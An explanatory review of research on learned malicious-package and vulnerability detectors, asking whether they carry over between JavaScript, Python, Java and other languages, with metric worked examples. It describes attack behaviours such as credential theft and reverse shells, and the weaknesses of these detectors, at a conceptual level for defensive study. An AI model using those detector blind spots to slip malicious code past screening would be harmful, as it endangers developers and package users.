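# Do learned malicious code detectors work across programming languages and frameworks?

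## What is a learned malicious code detector?

A learned malicious code detector is a program that predicts whether someone wrote a piece of code to do harm, for example to steal passwords or to open a hidden connection to an attacker's computer. It is called "learned" because its ability to flag code comes from training. Developers either train a model on labelled examples of harmful and harmless code, or ask a language model that learned about code in its general training.

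Most of these detectors screen package registries, which are public collections of ready-made code that programmers download. The research focuses mainly on npm, for JavaScript, and PyPI, for Python. Anyone can upload a package, and some people upload packages designed to steal. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on March 31, 2026, in which attackers put code for stealing cloud credentials into litellm, a popular Python package. The attack affected an estimated 40,000 downloads. Newer detectors called output monitors check what an AI system writes, before or after anyone uses it.

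Developers usually train a detector on examples in one or two languages, and people then run it on whatever code they need to check, including code in other languages. Its score on the languages it was trained on doesn't establish how well it works on the others.

### Three tasks that look alike

Detecting malicious code means finding code that somebody intended to be harmful. Ryan and colleagues give the example of a PyPI package called 11Cent-999.0.4, in which one of the 75 lines sends data about the user's directories to the attacker.

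Finding vulnerable code means finding mistakes, usually made by programmers who meant no harm. *A systematic literature Review for Transformer-based Software Vulnerability detection* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines vulnerabilities as "potential loopholes in software that attackers can exploit to cause harm". Researchers sort these flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard list that had 943 entries in version 4.17.

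The last task is detecting whether an AI wrote the code, regardless of whether the code is harmful. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a public competition on this task with 500,000 training samples, each labeled "human" or "machine".

Whether code is malicious, whether it is vulnerable and whether a person or a language model wrote it are independent questions. A language model can write a harmless sorting function, a person can write a password stealer, and either can leave a vulnerability in a login page. But researchers use the same kinds of model for all three tasks, and few have tested directly whether malicious code detectors carry over to new languages. Much of the evidence therefore comes by analogy from vulnerability and authorship detection, and a result from one task may not hold for another.

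### Why the same call can be innocent or not

Malicious code rarely needs special tools. It starts processes, reads files and sends web requests, as does much ordinary software. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish capability, what a call makes possible, from intent, the purpose it serves. Their example is `child_process.exec`, which runs an operating system command from JavaScript. A build script uses it to prepare a package for use, and a reverse shell uses it to give an attacker a command line on the victim's machine, so the call alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

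The location of code in a package isn't enough to identify it as malicious either. npm lets a package run scripts automatically during installation. Of the 6,420 malicious package versions that the team collected, 72% abuse these scripts, but legitimate build tools such as husky and prisma use them too.

Two hand-written tools in the same comparison make opposite kinds of errors. Packj, in its static mode, flags any package that uses one of 56 sensitive calls. It catches nearly 99% of the malicious packages but also flags 6,234 of the 7,288 harmless ones. GENIE's rule for data theft requires at least three different pieces of system information to flow to the same web address. GENIE almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses more than half of the malware.

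Evidence of intent has to come from the call's context. One source is the combination of actions. Many programs look up the name of the machine they run on, but few send it to a stranger's server. Another source is the package's purpose. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (Guo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency wallet library that sends token data to an outside chat service, which a wallet doesn't need to do.

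### The families of detector

Learned detectors contrast with detectors that use hand-written rules. *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection* (2026) describes the rule-based detector in Warehouse, the software behind PyPI. It scans only the installation script, `setup.py`, for known dangerous constructs such as calls that start processes or access the network. An expert chose these patterns, and anyone can read them.

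The simplest learned detectors are classifiers over counted features. Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues (2023), in *On the Feasibility of Cross-Language Detection of Malicious Packages*, turn each package into 141 language-independent numbers and train decision trees on them. Some of the numbers are counts of file types. Others measure how scrambled the package's text looks, because attackers often disguise their commands. To measure this, the method replaces each character with its kind: U for upper case, L for lower case, D for a digit, S for a symbol. The disguised command `YmFzaA==` becomes ULULLUSS, while the ordinary word `while` becomes LLLLL. Shannon entropy then measures how mixed the kinds are. It is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each kind, which gives about 1.56 bits for the first string and zero for the second. The classifier judges the whole package from these statistics,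 without any information about what the command does.

A fine-tuned language model is first trained on large amounts of text or code, then trained further on labelled examples. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents Cerebro, a detector of this type. A parser first searches the package for 16 kinds of suspicious behaviour. Cerebro then orders the findings, starting with code that runs at installation, and describes them in plain words, such as "import network module, use URL, use network module call". A fine-tuned model such as BERT uses this description to classify the package as malicious or benign. The descriptions are meant to make Python and JavaScript attacks look alike. Many other detectors based on fine-tuned models skip this step and give the model the source code directly.

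Some detectors simply prompt a general language model to judge whether code is malicious, with no extra training. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect npm Malicious Packages* (2024) presents one such workflow, SocketAI. Its reported scores with GPT-4 imply that it caught roughly 95% of the malicious packages in a set of 5,115. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt the workflow for their npm comparison with the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini, it caught 44%. They blame the workflow's design, in which one step instructs the model to challenge its own accusations and at most 20 files are read per package. But the model and the packages also changed, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed.

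The last family gives the language model known attacks to compare against. IntelGuard, the system in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, draws on a library of malicious snippets and expert explanations taken from security companies' reports. It extracts the code around each sensitive call, retrieves the most similar known attacks, and asks the model whether the code fits the package's purpose. In the npm comparison, it ran on GPT-4.1 mini, as SocketAI did, and caught 94% of the malware. This result calls for some caution because Wenbo Guo is first author of both the system and the comparison that ranks it first. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) gives some support from a different system. Adding a second check with retrieved behaviour patterns to two rule-based scanners raised the share of their flags that were correct from 35% to 81%, while they caught about as much malware as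 before.

These detectors also differ in how much code they classify at a time. Cerebro and the feature counters give one verdict per package, and IntelGuard works from slices up to a package. Ryan and colleagues gave their models one file from each package. In vulnerability detection the usual unit is the function, a named block of code, which 40 of the 80 studies in Naseer and colleagues' review use. An output monitor checks an AI response, which may be a whole program or a few changed lines. The unit matters because a detector can miss an attack that lies outside it. In the npm collection, 21% of the malicious packages have no malicious JavaScript in any file. Their attack is a command in the package's configuration, which a detector that checks only functions would miss.

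### Language, framework and idiom

Code can be unfamiliar to a detector in several ways. Suppose a program has the harmless job of reading a picture file named in a visitor's web request and sending it back.

In Python, a programmer might write this with Flask, a framework for web applications (a framework is a library that fixes how a program is structured). The program gets the file name from `request.args.get('p')` and opens the file with `open(filename)`. GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, the manual page for a hand-written rule, shows that the visitor can ask for `/etc/passwd`, the system's password file, instead of a picture. The safe version works out where the path really leads, then checks that this location is inside the picture folder.

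A change of language replaces nearly every name. In the JavaScript edition of GitHub's *Uncontrolled data used in path expression*, the program runs on plain Node, the usual way to run JavaScript on a server. Now `url.parse` extracts the name and `fs.readFileSync` reads the file. The safe version follows the same logic as in Python, but the traps differ a little. Python's `os.path.join` discards the folder if the visitor supplies a full path, so an attacker can get out without typing a single "..". The unsafe JavaScript version glues folder and name together as text, and there the ".." is what does the damage. (This step also drops Flask. Language and framework tend to change together in practice, which makes their effects hard to pull apart.)

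The next example keeps JavaScript and changes only the framework. Express is a web framework for Node, and its version 5 documentation, *Response*, describes a ready-made call, `res.sendFile`. If the programmer sets the option `root` to the picture folder, Express itself checks that the path stays inside. The program is still safe, although the programmer's code no longer contains the check. A detector that had learned to associate safety with a visible comparison of paths would not find one here and might well raise a false alarm.

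A change of idiom, the habitual way of writing something, is smaller still. The Express version 4 documentation uses `function (req, res) { ... }` for the code that answers a request, and the version 5 page uses `(req, res) => { ... }`. The two do the same thing in these examples, so a detector would be wrong to change its verdict from one to the other.

Hand-written rules can also be limited to particular frameworks, but those limits are written into the rules. Fluid Attacks' *Python Flask Open Path Traversal* documents a file-reading rule that runs only when the code imports Flask. A learned detector may depend on Flask just as heavily, but nobody will know until they test it on code that doesn't use Flask.

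### Trained on several languages, or new to one

Two very different experiments are called "cross-language". One is joint training, in which the detector is trained on examples from several languages and then tested on new packages in those same languages. Ladisa and colleagues did this with 102 malicious JavaScript packages and 92 malicious Python ones. Zhang and colleagues' "bi-lingual" test is also joint training, since they train on both registries and test on one of them. Success in these tests shows that a single detector can work for two languages, but not whether it would work for a third.

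Zero-shot transfer is the harder test, in which the detector receives no task-specific examples from the target language. The SemEval competition includes this test for authorship. Its training code is in C++, Python and Java, and the test set adds Go, PHP, C#, C and JavaScript. About 457,000 of the 500,000 training samples are Python. A language model's general training will normally have included the "unseen" languages, so the model lacks only labelled examples for this task. Ryan and colleagues use "zero-shot" differently, to mean a prompt that contains no worked examples, whatever the language.

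Few studies test either type of detector across languages. Naseer and colleagues found that only six of 80 vulnerability studies worked with more than one language.

### Reading the scores

All the usual scores come from four counts. These are IntelGuard's in the npm comparison:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 6,023 | 397 | 6,420 |
| Harmless packages | 108 | 7,180 | 7,288 |

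Recall is the share of malicious packages that the detector flags, here 6,023 out of 6,420, or 93.8%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless packages that it flags, here 108 out of 7,288, or 1.5%. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious, here 6,023 out of 6,131, or 98.2%. Nearly half of the packages in this test are malicious, and the same detector would have lower precision where malicious packages are rarer.

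F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 comes to 96.0%. It doesn't count the 7,180 harmless packages that IntelGuard correctly passed, so F1 alone doesn't show how often a detector will flag harmless packages. Authorship studies often report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for human code and machine code.

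It also helps to know how many items a score is based on. Ryan and colleagues report average F1 between 0.40 and 0.99 for 13 prompted models. They drew on a collection of 4,070 packages, but to save money they ran this test on a sample of 103 files, 10 of them malicious. They tested each model on the same files many times with different prompts and settings, but missing one malicious file still lowers recall in that run by 10 percentage points.

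Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was trained on and the data it is used on. It can make a good score misleading. In *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Chauhan and Nur (2026) report an authorship detector whose macro F1 was 0.993 on validation data but 0.845 on a test with unseen languages and types of code.

Leakage is information in the training data that reveals test answers, and its simplest form is copies of the test items. Ladisa and colleagues guarded against leakage by removing old versions and near-identical packages, which cut their malicious JavaScript samples from 2,071 to 102.

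A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but isn't what makes code harmful. Length could be a shortcut in Ryan and colleagues' source data, where the median malicious package has 36 lines and the median harmless one has 288, so they selected short harmless packages for their test.

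## Do malicious package detectors carry over between JavaScript and Python?

Attackers often do the same thing in both languages. Zhang and colleagues compare two real malicious packages, dpp_client from PyPI and botbait from npm. Their code has almost no words in common, but both packages collect details about the victim's machine and send them to a remote server. The Python package gets the details by running commands such as `whoami` and sends them with `urllib`, while the JavaScript package reads them from Node's `process` object and sends them with `http`.

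A detector might therefore learn an attack from one language and recognise it in the other. So far this has worked poorly for detectors that depend on labelled packages, and much better for one that relies on a large general language model. But the better result was measured on known attacks, and such scores can fall sharply on new uploads.

### Training on both languages at once

Ladisa and colleagues ran the early direct test to get around a shortage of samples. They took their packages from *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a public archive that started with 174 packages and has grown through contributions. By October 2022 it held 2,071 malicious JavaScript packages and 273 malicious Python packages.

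Most of these were near-copies. Keeping only the latest version of each package left 1,505 JavaScript packages and 225 Python packages. Keeping one package from each known campaign (a batch with the same malicious behaviour under different names) left 1,408 and 133. The team then merged packages that had the same value on every feature, which left 102 and 92. The archive originally held nearly eight times as many malicious packages for JavaScript as for Python, but after these steps the two sets were about the same size.

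The 141 features leave out the names of specific calls, because those differ between languages. Of these features, 91 each count the files with a given extension. Others record whether the package runs code at installation and how many words, lines and web addresses it contains. Others count suspicious strings, such as paths to sensitive files, and measure how often plus signs and square brackets appear, since attackers use them to assemble hidden text.

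The entropy features work the same way in any language. Take the harmless label `Jan-2023`, which becomes ULLSDDDD. By the same formula as before, its entropy is:

(1/8 × 3) + (2/8 × 2) + (1/8 × 3) + (4/8 × 1) = 1.75 bits

The label comes to 1.75 bits in either a Python or a JavaScript file. That is higher than the 1.56 bits of `YmFzaA==`, the disguised command from the previous section, so a high value for one string doesn't show that a package is malicious. The classifier instead uses the mean, spread, upper quartile and maximum across all the strings in a package, along with the other features.

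For harmless examples, Ladisa and colleagues downloaded 918 popular JavaScript packages and 828 popular Python ones, about nine for every malicious package. They tried three kinds of tree-based classifier, and the best was XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Because they had so few samples, they kept no separate test set and used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four fifths of the data, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats until every package has been tested. Each fifth holds only about 20 malicious packages per language, so missing one lowers recall on that fifth by roughly five percentage points.

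A detector trained on both JavaScript and Python samples missed more malicious packages in each language than one trained on that language alone. On JavaScript, recall fell from 75.5% to 63.5%, while precision barely changed (96.5% to 97.1%). On Python, recall fell from 63.9% to 55.6%, but precision rose from 74.4% to 87.1%. These differences are uncertain because recall on Python varied by about 13 points between cross-validation folds.

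Zhang and colleagues retested the same detector on a larger dataset and found that joint training made little difference. Recall rose from 35.4% to 39.5% on npm and fell from 61.5% to 60.2% on PyPI.

### Ten days of live uploads

Ladisa and colleagues then ran their XGBoost models on 31,292 packages uploaded to the two registries between October 24 and November 2, 2022. They manually checked every package that at least one model flagged.

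| Registry | Model trained on | Flagged and malicious | Flagged but harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | JavaScript | 38 | 1,229 | 3.0% |
| npm | both languages | 37 | 1,083 | 3.3% |
| PyPI | Python | 15 | 485 | 3.0% |
| PyPI | both languages | 17 | 385 | 4.2% |

(The paper prints 3.4% and 4.4% for the two-language model. Those figures match true alarms divided by false alarms, where precision divides by all alarms.)

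The two-language model raised 12% fewer false alarms on npm and 21% fewer on PyPI while catching about as many attacks, which saves reviewers real work. But a model with 97.1% precision on JavaScript in cross-validation had only 3.3% precision on live npm uploads.

This is partly because malicious packages are much rarer in a live registry than in the training data, but the detector itself also did worse. Its cross-validation scores imply that it flagged about 0.2% of harmless JavaScript packages. On live npm uploads it flagged about 9.3%, assuming the packages it didn't flag were harmless. If the rate had stayed at 0.2%, the detector would have raised around 25 false alarms instead of 1,083, and precision would have been about 60%.

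Ladisa and colleagues took their harmless training examples from popular projects, whereas most of the live false alarms were tiny packages that did almost nothing. People upload these to reserve a name or try out the registry, and one contained only its creator's CV. The number of Markdown files, the format of most README pages, was among the most influential features in the JavaScript model. On npm, 82% of the packages that passed had such a file, against 25% of the confirmed malicious ones. A missing README is a reasonable sign of malware, but it is just as common in beginners' test uploads. The model had been trained on the language in all of these cases, so the failure did not come from switching languages.

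Nobody checked the packages that the models classified as harmless, so live recall is unknown, but it can't have been high on PyPI. News reports named 12 malicious Python packages from the same ten days that every model had missed. The models had found 20 others between them, so there were at least 32 malicious packages. The two-language model caught 17, so its recall was at most 53%. The 12 missed packages were copies of harmless ones with a single malicious line added, so nearly everything the features measured was ordinary code.

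The scan also turned up two Python packages that record keystrokes, a behaviour absent from the training data, and one campaign that ran on both registries at once. (The totals include four packages that play Rick Astley's *Never Gonna Give You Up* during installation. The registries declined to remove those.)

All of this is evidence about joint training, not about the harder test of a language with no labelled examples.

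### Training on one registry and testing on the other

Zhang and colleagues ran that harder test with Cerebro, their detector that describes a package's suspicious behaviour in plain words for a fine-tuned language model. It looks for 16 behaviours in four groups: reading information, sending data, encoding text, and running a payload. Cerebro ignores the package's name, maintainer and publication date because registries differ in what they record.

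Cerebro orders the behaviours using a call graph, a map of which function calls which. It puts installation code first, then code that runs when a program imports the package, then ordinary functions. Within each group, it follows the calls in the order they would run, so a download followed by a command gives a different description from the reverse.

The classifier takes English phrases as input, not JavaScript or Python code. For each language, a person had to write a program that produces these phrases and specify which calls count as using the network or starting a process. The test therefore measures whether the classifier carries over between languages once a person has defined this translation.

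The data were 887 malicious and 2,398 harmless packages from PyPI, and 1,788 malicious and 4,993 harmless ones from npm. The results below are for RoBERTa, one of three language models tested. The last column is calculated from the precision, recall and size of each set, so it is approximate.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | PyPI | 96.0% | 91.7% | 1.4% |
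| both | PyPI | 96.1% | 90.9% | 1.4% |
| npm only | PyPI | 75.1% | 44.1% | 5.4% |
| npm | npm | 98.5% | 92.9% | 0.5% |
| both | npm | 98.9% | 93.9% | 0.4% |
| PyPI only | npm | 46.5% | 92.7% | 38% |

The detector again seems to work when trained on both registries, but it fails without examples from the target registry. When trained only on npm, it misses more than half of the Python malware. A detector trained only on PyPI still catches JavaScript malware, but it also flags more than a third of the harmless JavaScript packages, which would make it useless as a filter.

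Zhang and colleagues suggest that some malicious behaviours are not common to both registries, which fits the misses on PyPI fairly well. In their live scan, a larger share of malware on npm than on PyPI only stole information, so a detector trained on npm may have few examples of other behaviours. It is less clear why a detector trained on PyPI flags so many harmless npm packages. The team calls the set-up an extreme case because a real registry would rarely have no known malware. That is fair for npm and PyPI, but the set-up is realistic for some smaller registries.

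An ablation of Cerebro replaced its language model with a plain decision tree, which received the same behaviours as a list of features. When trained and tested on the same registry, the tree did almost as well as the language model, with recall of 89.4% on PyPI and 92.2% on npm. Its recall was only 11.0% when trained on npm and tested on PyPI, and 8.4% in the other direction. Testing only on familiar languages would therefore have made the language model seem unnecessary.

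The plain-word descriptions also matter. Without the step that turns behaviours into words, RoBERTa's recall fell from 44.1% to 2.0% when it was trained on npm and tested on PyPI. In the other direction, it caught 98.9% of the malware at 28.0% precision, which is close to flagging everything, since about 26% of the npm test packages are malicious. Removing the order of the behaviours hurt performance far less. Cerebro's limited transfer seems to depend on what the model had already learned about words like "network" and "URL" in its general training.

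Another result suggests that some of what a detector learns from Python packages carries over to JavaScript. Zhang and colleagues scanned new uploads for several months with a jointly trained Cerebro, then retrained it with 750 additional Python packages that it had flagged in March 2023 (229 malicious, 521 false alarms). They tested the new version on 1,504 npm packages that the old one had flagged between July and October. Precision rose from 32.2% to 76.3%, although the added data contained no JavaScript. Correcting mistakes on Python packages seems to have corrected similar mistakes on JavaScript ones. However, the team didn't report recall for this test, and a detector can raise its precision by flagging fewer packages, even if it then misses more malicious ones.

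### Patterns from PyPI, applied to npm

PyGuard, the system presented in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, has the strongest transfer result so far. Its knowledge comes only from PyPI. Its developers ran four rule-based scanners over 18,137 Python packages, about half of them malicious, and collected the code that the scanners flagged, including false positives. GPT-4.1 then described each step in that code, and human experts merged the descriptions into 327 kinds of action, such as "create socket".

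Next, a pattern-mining program searched for sequences of actions that separate malicious code from harmless code. It kept 304 patterns, of which 86 occur only in malicious code, 192 only in harmless code, and 26 in both. One malicious pattern opens a network connection and then redirects a program's input and output through it, which is how a reverse shell works.

To check a new package, PyGuard uses GPT-4.1 to translate each file into a list of actions. If the list contains a pattern that occurs only in malicious code, PyGuard flags the package. Otherwise, it retrieves similar known cases and uses GPT-4.1 to classify the package.

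To test the Python patterns on another registry, the developers applied them unchanged to 1,762 npm packages. The 809 malicious packages came from *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, and the 953 harmless ones were popular downloads. Accuracy is the share of packages that a detector judged correctly.

| Detector | Malicious packages missed | Harmless packages flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget (hand-written rules) | 80 | 734 | 53.8% |
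| Cerebro | 226 | 2 | 87.3% |
| GuardDog (hand-written rules) | 85 | 19 | 94.1% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 43 | 15 | 96.7% |
| PyGuard | 20 | 14 | 98.1% |

The full system scored 98.07% with patterns that came from another language, which is impressive. It beat GuardDog, whose rules were made for npm, and Cerebro, which also lost accuracy on newer Python packages elsewhere in the study. But the more important result is that GPT-4.1 alone, with no patterns, came within 1.4 percentage points of the full system.

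So most of the transfer comes from the language model. The patterns cut GPT-4.1's errors from 149 to 21 (86%) on the main PyPI test, and from 58 to 34 (41%) on npm. The Python patterns seem to help with JavaScript, but only about half as much as with Python. The developers note that patterns from PyPI don't cover npm's own kinds of installation script.

Even that 41% depends on GPT-4.1, which writes the lists of actions that the patterns are applied to. It can do this for JavaScript because its general training included plenty of JavaScript. In Cerebro, a programmer had to write the conversion from code to actions by hand. A fair test of the patterns themselves would repeat the npm experiment with weaker models. The study reports results with weaker models only for PyPI, where the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on recent packages, compared with 97.4% for GPT-4.1.

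A language model doesn't guarantee transfer either. In their work on IntelGuard, Guo and colleagues ran the prompting workflow SocketAI on both registries with two smaller relatives of GPT-4.1. It caught 87% of the malicious packages on PyPI and 44% on npm. They put the gap down to tricks specific to JavaScript and to attacks spread over several files. The choice of model matters as well, to judge by the wide spread of scores that Ryan and colleagues found on Python alone. (IntelGuard itself scored about 99% on both registries, but its library of known attacks covers both, so this isn't a transfer test.)

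PyGuard's npm score may also be too high because the malicious packages come from an archive that has been public since 2020, and GPT-4.1 may have been trained on some of them or on articles about them. There is no test of this for npm, but for PyPI, *Cutting the Gordian Knot* includes a set of packages chosen to postdate GPT-4.1's training data. GPT-4.1 by itself caught 79% of the malware in that set, compared with 98% on the main PyPI test. The newer attacks may be harder to detect, but memorization could explain part of the gap.

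The test set may also contain many near-copies, since Ladisa and colleagues found many when they filtered the same archive. If a similar share of the 809 packages in this test are near-copies, PyGuard's lead of 23 detections could come from one or two campaigns.

Finally, the harmless packages are popular ones, as in Ladisa and colleagues' cross-validation. PyGuard did well on live PyPI uploads, where registry staff confirmed 219 of the 233 packages it flagged. That is a far better record than 3% or 4%, but PyGuard was applying Python patterns to Python packages. The npm test had no live stage, so it doesn't show how PyGuard would handle the thousands of tiny, pointless, harmless packages that people upload to npm.

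### Ruby, Rust, Go and other registries

Published tests of learned malicious code detectors are very hard to find for languages other than JavaScript and Python. Rule-based tools cover more languages. Microsoft's OSS Detect Backdoor covers 15 ecosystems, since its developers can add a registry by writing rules for it. A learned detector needs examples of malicious code, at least for testing, and most languages have few.

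*A Large-scale Fine-grained Analysis of Packages in Open-Source Software Ecosystems* (2024) gathered 686 malicious packages from npm, 259 from PyPI and 43 from RubyGems, Ruby's registry. The collection in *Towards Classifying Benign And Malicious Packages Using Machine Learning* (2025) is even more skewed toward npm, with 1,041 packages from npm, 113 from PyPI, 16 from RubyGems and one from crates.io, Rust's registry. That study trained its classifier only on npm packages and warns that the results may not hold for other registries.

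Larger collections are less helpful than their size suggests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, listed 23,425 malicious packages from ten ecosystems, most of them from PyPI and npm. For about 60% of the entries, the team had only a name and a version number, because registries delete malware when they find it. The team also found little variety in an existing set of 2,915 malicious Python packages, which formed only 25 groups when sorted by code similarity.

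Ruby is the obvious next language to test. In 2022, the archive that Ladisa and colleagues used held 813 malicious Ruby packages and four Java ones, though nobody knows how many would remain after the same filtering. They expected their features to work for any registry that lets packages run code at installation, including RubyGems and PHP's Composer. They named Ruby and PHP as future work.

The supply of malicious samples for a language can change quickly, as it did for Go. *GoLeash* (2025), which presents a tool that restricts what Go packages can do while they run, reported no known public dataset of malicious Go packages. It instead created samples by inserting attack behaviours known from other registries into harmless projects. A year later, *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) reported 2,289 malicious versions of Go modules, as Go's packages are called.

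That is more than enough for a test, but the modules all belong to one automated campaign. The attackers copied legitimate modules and added a disguised downloader, so a detector could score very well by recognising a single trick. The downloader also runs when a program imports the module, not at installation. Ladisa and colleagues' models relied heavily on installation scripts, which 81% of the malicious npm packages in their live scan used, but these Go modules would lack that clue.

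## Do vulnerability detectors work in languages they were not trained on?

Published results range from complete failure to high scores. One language model trained on flawed C and C++ programs flagged every Java program in its test, including the safe ones. Another model, also trained without labelled Java examples, had a reported F1 of 0.870 on Java. Much of this difference comes from the tests, because the better scores were on test code that resembles the training data in almost everything but language. The training method also matters.

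All of this evidence is about vulnerable code rather than malicious code, and the difference could affect how well detectors transfer to new languages. A vulnerability is often something missing, such as a check on a file path, while malicious code has to contain the harmful action. If vulnerability detectors fail in a new language, malicious code detectors may fail too, but these results don't show how often they would.

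### A detector that flagged everything

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned two small open language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. The training data came from the Juliet Test Suite, a set of short artificial programs from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that contains flawed functions and safe versions of them. Many of Juliet's function names and comments reveal which functions are flawed, so the team replaced the names and deleted the comments.

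The team then tested the models on the OWASP Benchmark, an artificial collection of 1,415 vulnerable and 1,325 safe Java programs (2,740 in total). The table below shows the results for Qwen, and its last column is recall minus the false positive rate (FPR), in percentage points.

| C/C++ training | Recall | FPR | F1 | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.0% | 76.3% | 0.653 | 6.7 |
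| about 3,100 samples | 94.8% | 86.6% | 0.688 | 8.3 |
| about 70,700 samples, one pass | 96.0% | 95.5% | 0.673 | 0.5 |
| about 70,700 samples, two passes | 100% | 100% | 0.681 | 0 |

By the end, Qwen flagged all 1,325 safe programs, yet its F1 was higher than before training. The arithmetic shows why. Anyone can flag all 2,740 programs without using a model at all, and the scores would be:

precision = 1,415 / 2,740 = 0.516

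recall = 1,415 / 1,415 = 1

F1 = 2 × 0.516 × 1 / (0.516 + 1) = 0.681

The untrained Qwen correctly passed 314 safe programs but had an F1 of only 0.653, so choosing between the two models by F1 would favor the one that flags every program.

Recall minus FPR is a better measure here. It is zero for a detector that flags safe and vulnerable code equally often, and 100 points for a perfect one. By this measure Qwen was never good at the task, since its best result on Java source text was 8.3 points. Training turned it from a weak detector that flagged most programs into one that flagged all of them. Llama already flagged nearly every program before any training, when it labeled only 8 of the 1,325 safe programs as safe.

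The F1 score for flagging everything also depends on the share of vulnerable code in the test. Chen and colleagues ran a second test on 1,108 Python programs written with Flask, of which 420 (38%) are vulnerable. Flagging all 1,108 gives an F1 of 0.550, compared with 0.681 for the Java set. An F1 of 0.60 would therefore be better than flagging everything on the Python test but worse on the Java test. Qwen also did badly on the Python test, where its false positive rate rose from 70.3% to 85.8% after training on the 3,100 samples.

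### Syntax trees in place of source text

Chen and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the names and phrasing that go with flaws in C and C++, and that it raised alarms on Java code that looked similar. To test this, they took the Qwen model trained on the 3,100 samples and changed only its input, giving it each Java program as a syntax tree, the nested outline that a parser makes of code. In a tree, `x = a + b` becomes an assignment that contains the variable `x` and an addition, which itself contains `a` and `b`. If the alarms depended on how the code looks as text, this change should remove many of them.

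The FPR fell from 86.6% to 58.3%, but recall also fell, from 94.8% to 72.3%. Of the 1,147 false alarms, 427 disappeared, but 53 new ones appeared and the model caught 319 fewer real vulnerabilities. Recall minus FPR improved from 8.3 to 14.0 points, though the model still flagged more than half of the safe programs.

Trees don't help in general. When reading trees, Qwen flagged 99.9% of the safe Java programs without any training and 99.5% after training on trees. The drop in false alarms appeared only when a model trained on text read trees, which suggests that some of its alarms depended on the form of the text.

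Two details support this account. On the Python test, Qwen at first flagged 5.2% of the safe programs in the category for weak random numbers. After training on C and C++ it flagged 56.2% of them, and with trees the rate returned to 5.2%. (The results by category give no recall for Python, so the model may also have stopped catching real flaws.) In Java, the trained model flagged only 10% of the safe programs that use the AES/GCM cipher mode, but 96% of those that use AES/CCM, which the benchmark also counts as safe. A model that relied on how secure the encryption is would flag both groups at similar rates. These groups have only 40 and 26 programs, though, and the untrained model showed nearly the same bias.

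Other results fit the memorisation account less well:

- The trees still contain the names. Java's `Random` and `SecureRandom` are both visible in them, so the probe changed the arrangement and length of the input without removing the words. The trees are about four times as long as the source text, and the model may simply flag less when its input looks strange.
- Chen and colleagues checked whether the overlap in words between languages predicted which kinds of flaw would improve most with trees. It explained about 1% of the variation.
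- Alarms also rose for flaws that were absent from the training data. For insecure cookies, recall went from 8% to 97% and the FPR from 0% to 81%. The model can't have memorised cues for a flaw it had no examples of. Training seems to have made it readier to flag anything.
- 720 of the 1,147 false alarms remained.

The Python results are another reason for caution. Training lowered recall minus false positive rate from 19.0 points to 11.8, and using trees raised it only to 14.4.

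Chen and colleagues suggest using the trees as a filter, so that a detector raises an alarm only when it flags both versions of a program. With this filter, recall on the Java test would be at most 72.3%, and the detector would still raise hundreds of false alarms.

The experiment also lacks a control to show how much of the problem comes from the change of language. None of the results tables includes a test on C or C++ programs outside the model's training data. Java was new to the model, but so were the OWASP Benchmark's test-case style and its web-application code, so the model might have done just as badly on a C++ test in the same style.

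### Six language pairs

*Verify Before You Fix* (Gajjar, 2026) reports a much better result. The study trained a detector on one language and tested it on another, for all six ordered pairs of Java, Python and C++. The dataset had 120,000 files, half of them vulnerable, with 40,000 in each language.

The detector combines two descriptions of each file. The first comes from a syntax tree that groups more than 200 language-specific node types into 47 categories shared by all languages. A function definition, for example, gets the same label in Python as in Java. A graph neural network turns this tree into a list of numbers. The second description comes from Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small language model for code, which turns the source text into another list. The detector then weighs the two lists for each file to classify it.

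Across the six pairs, F1 ranged from 0.744 (Java to Python) to 0.782 (C++ to Java). The abstract gives the range as "74.43–80.12% F1", but 80.12% is the accuracy for C++ to Java.

Gajjar credits the shared syntax tree, calling it "the primary driver of generalization", and describes the transfer of the language model alone as poor. The results point the other way. These are averages over the three languages and the six pairs:

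| Input to the detector | F1, same language | F1, new language | Accuracy, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| syntax tree only | 0.800 | 0.543 | 58.3% |
| language model only | 0.751 | 0.698 | 73.0% |
| both | 0.895 | 0.763 | 78.5% |

The tree is the better input when the language stays the same, but in a new language its accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from chance. The language model's performance hardly drops. Adding the tree to the language model raises F1 by 0.065, so the tree still contributes, but less than the language model does.

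Gajjar argues for the shared tree from another experiment, in which replacing it with language-specific trees cut F1 in new languages by 23%. That would lower the combined detector's F1 to about 0.58, well below the 0.698 that the language model reached alone. So the experiment mainly shows that incompatible trees make detection worse, and doesn't show that the shared tree is responsible for the transfer to new languages.

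This agrees with the evidence from Cerebro and PyGuard on malicious packages, where most of what carried over between registries also seemed to come from a language model's general training.

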